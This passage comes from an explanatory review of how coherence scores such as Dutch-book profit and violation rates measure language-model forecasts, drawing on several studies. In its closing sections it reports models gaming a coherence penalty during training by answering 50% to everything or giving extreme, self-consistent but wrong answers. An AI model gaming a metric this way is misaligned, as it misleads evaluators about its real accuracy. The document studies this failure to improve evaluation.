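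The subsidy changes these rates too. Paleka and colleagues also report results for GPT-4o with V divided by the number of questions in the tuple. The violation rate stays at 49% for negation but falls from 65% to 54% for chained conditionals and from 35% to 23% for expected evidence.

### Fixed-stake profit on newer models

More recent tests use other scores. Andrews and Sarkar use the fixed-stake profit L, Li and colleagues mainly use the raw gap, and Potash uses a gap in log-odds. None of these three 2026 preprints reports V or G, so they can't show whether G still tracks accuracy better than V on current models.

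Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The average L ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. L is also the largest change to any one probability needed to reach the nearest coherent forecast, so on a typical day at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities had to move by about 20 percentage points.

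Accuracy varied much less than L. Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and the 95% interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for only 32 of the 105 pairs, compared with 101 pairs for L. Even so, the model rankings by Brier score and by L largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This is stronger evidence of a link with accuracy than the 2024 results, but it still calls for caution. Ten of the 15 models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly, because moving to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the total squared error whatever the outcome. For Mistral, that reduction would average at least 0.003 per forecast, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

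Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. A model that had memorized them would have a perfect Brier score and an L of zero, which would create a correlation without any forecasting skill. No model came close to a perfect score, so none had memorized the outcomes fully, but partial memorization could still have affected the rankings. Daily stock returns are also very hard to predict, so good accuracy on this test may mostly come from giving sensible long-run frequencies.

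L also depends on which events the tester includes. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about two stocks. Each set has four events about stock A, one for each range its return could fall in, and four joint events about both stocks. In a linked set, the joint events pair one of A's ranges with every possibility for stock B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In an unlinked set, the joint events involve different ranges of A, so their probabilities need not add up to any particular total.

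For GPT-OSS-120B, L was 0.0010 higher on linked sets in the test with two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days. These differences are large relative to the model's average L of 0.0021 in the main test. The additional equality gives any noisy forecaster another way to be incoherent, so the differences do not show that the model reasons worse about linked questions.

How a tester asks the questions can matter even more. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single prompt, L fell almost to the level that rounding alone could produce. L rose sharply when the prompt included a remark from the user such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and even a remark about having had coffee that morning raised it. In the test on returns two, five and ten years ahead, L was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its level for next-day returns. A published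 score therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and a developer could lower it substantially through the choice of prompt.

### A lower violation rate with larger errors

The average gap and the violation rate rank Jev and Qwen3.8-27B in opposite orders. Li and colleagues compared the two models on 480 negation pairs. The questions were about classifying texts, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, not about future events. For Qwen, they used both the probabilities it wrote out and its first-token probabilities (the chances it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word).

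| | Jev | Qwen, written | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
| Both answers on the same side of 50% | 32 pairs | 57 pairs | 200 pairs |
| Average log-odds gap | 0.41 | not reported | 2.15 |

By violation rate, Qwen's written answers are more coherent than Jev's. By average gap, they are about half as coherent.

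The third row helps explain the reversal. Of the written pairs, 11.9%, or 57 pairs, had a gap above 0.1. The same number had both answers on the same side of 50%, so these are probably mostly the same pairs. Qwen usually wrote 5% or 95%. If it had answered 95% to both questions in all 57 pairs, each gap would be 0.9, and those pairs alone would bring the average gap to 0.107, close to the actual 0.122. Qwen seems to have been either almost perfectly consistent or flatly contradictory. Jev had 91 pairs with a gap above 0.1, but at most 32 of them had both answers on the same side of 50%.

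The better model depends on the use. Jev is better for someone who accepts any statement rated above 50%, because it would less often lead them to accept or reject both a statement and its negation. Someone who needs each pair of probabilities to add up to within 0.1 of 1, and can discard the pairs that don't, would keep more of Qwen's. Jev would do much better on V, because answering 95% to both a statement and its negation gives a V of 1.66, compared with 0.041 for answering 60% to both.

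Qwen's first-token probabilities are less coherent than Jev's on all four measures. The size of the difference in log-odds is less certain because it depends on where Li and colleagues clip the probabilities. With limits of 1% and 99%, about 18% of Qwen's first-token answers are at a limit, compared with 0.5% of Jev's. Changing the limits to 5% and 95% reduces the difference between the models from 1.74 to 1.24.

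The table also shows that Qwen's average gap more than doubles when the tester reads its first-token probabilities instead of its written ones. On average, the written answers to a pair add up to more than 100%, and the first-token answers add up to less. These scores therefore depend heavily on how the tester gets a probability out of the model, and two studies that use different methods may get different results for the same model.

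### Whether large gaps point to wrong answers

More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but this correlation across models doesn't identify which of a model's answers to distrust. Potash also looked at individual answers, using problems whose correct probabilities are known.

In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from each source's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct chance that one newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The chance of closure is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is 30.7%. The gap is the difference between the model's direct answer for the overall chance and the one implied by its other answers.

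| Model | Average log-odds gap | Gaps above 0.1, of 130 | Gaps above 0.5, of 130 | Average error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 36 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 39 | 4 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 39 | 16 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 57 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 67 | 25 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 71 | 26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 77 | 32 | 0.50 |

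Apart from ties, the average gap and the number of violations rank the models in the same order, unlike in the comparison of Jev and Qwen. The tolerance still affects how Opus and DeepSeek compare. They have the same number of gaps above 0.1, but DeepSeek has four times as many as Opus above 0.5.

Across the seven models, the average gap and the average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85. Within each model, the gap on a problem and the error of the direct answer have a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 have average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as direct answers with a gap of 0.1 or less, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus have too few large gaps for a reliable estimate.

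Potash points out that some of this relationship is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A large gap is therefore a useful warning when the truth is unknown, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

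More reasoning did not make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and had larger gaps. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared each model's answers to three wordings of the same problem. The gaps were no larger or smaller for the wordings that led to longer reasoning.

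### Scoring well by always answering 50%

A forecaster can get a good coherence score without knowing anything. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks and fails only the "but", conditional probability and chained conditional checks.

A forecaster who always answers 50% has a V of 0.170 on "but", 0.069 on conditional probability, 0.185 on chained conditional and zero on the other seven checks, so its average V is 0.042. Its average G is 0.167, and its violation rate is 30% under either score. This forecaster looks more coherent on all three measures than o1-mini, which on platform questions has an average V of 0.06, an average G of 0.25 and an average violation rate from V of 46%.

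On the 2028 questions, GPT-4o has a better average V than this forecaster (0.029 compared with 0.042) but a slightly worse average G (0.172 compared with 0.167).

Adding checks that a constant answer fails would help only partly, because a forecaster can be coherent and uninformative in other ways. A tester can compare the model's results with those of a forecaster who always answers 50%, and check whether the model's answers vary between questions. If some outcomes are known, the Brier score is a better safeguard.

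### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model coherent also makes it more accurate, as might be expected if incoherent models are less accurate. They applied their arbitrage program, ArbitrageForecaster, to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds, using a different check or pair of checks each time. The table gives the results after four rounds on news questions.

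| Check used for the repair | Average V on that check | Violation rate on that check | Average V, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003; 0.013 → 0.001 | 43% → 6%; 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

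Every repair improved the score on the check it used, but the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy. Repair by negation reduced V on negation by almost 90% but made the forecasts less accurate. Repairs by paraphrase and expected evidence improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues do not regard as a reliable gain. The improvement may also have little to do with logic, since repair by paraphrase just averages several answers, which often reduces squared error anyway.

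This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, because the theorem is about the total score for a tuple, not the score for each question. Suppose a model gives 80% to A and 40% to "not A", and A happens. Arbitrage changes these to 71% and 29%. The total squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.17, but the error on A itself rises from 0.04 to 0.08. If a model answers negated questions badly, using those answers to revise its forecasts for A will make them worse.

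Dragonevskiy found a similar problem when moving a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones without any training. Accuracy on statements and their negations rose from 53% to 61%, but accuracy on claims the model had judged in two wordings fell from 50% to 47%.

Repair does not guarantee coherence even on the check it uses. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of that rewording. The program averages the first two answers to get about 55% for the question, and the last two to get about 65% for the first rewording, so the revised answers still differ by ten points. More rounds usually reduce such differences, but Paleka and colleagues estimate that using all ten checks would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

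Here too, the average V and the violation rate could move in opposite directions. Repair by expected evidence reduced the average V on all ten checks, but on negation the violation rate rose from 43% to 53% while the average V fell from 0.036 to 0.025.

### Training against a Dutch book

Training gives a model more opportunity to exploit a score than repair does, because training changes the model's answers in whatever way lowers the penalty. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. Dragonevskiy's experiments with the fixed-stake profit show how this can happen.

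Before any training, Dragonevskiy measured L on four small models and planned to abandon the project if the median was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were below 0.05, and the median for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was only 0.0001. But the median covered only questions asked in the same format. When the same model judged a claim once as a yes-or-no question in Russian and once as a true-or-false question in English, the profit was above 0.25 on 13% of claims, so the two answers differed by more than 50 percentage points. Dragonevskiy therefore continued the project and included bets between formats in the training.

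The first training experiment compared two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simple facts. One used only the correct answers, and the other added a penalty equal to the profit from the best Dutch book on each pair of questions.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and profit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median L on negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |
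| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent. The penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negation but reduced accuracy. The four training runs differed in ways the averages don't show. Two dropped to chance on the chains of comparisons, while the best did as well as training on facts alone. Dragonevskiy found that the model failed in two ways, either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

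Adding the Brier score to the penalty mostly solved this. Over ten runs, the median L on negation fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. The Brier score by itself reduced L on negation to 0.118, so it accounts for part of that drop. It had no effect by itself on bets between formats, where only the profit penalty reduced the average profit, from 0.116 to 0.041.

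The method was less dependable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. A single author tested small models in a few runs, so the results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be in larger models. Unlike L, the Brier score requires outcomes, so this way of preventing a model from gaming L works only if the developer has enough questions with known answers.
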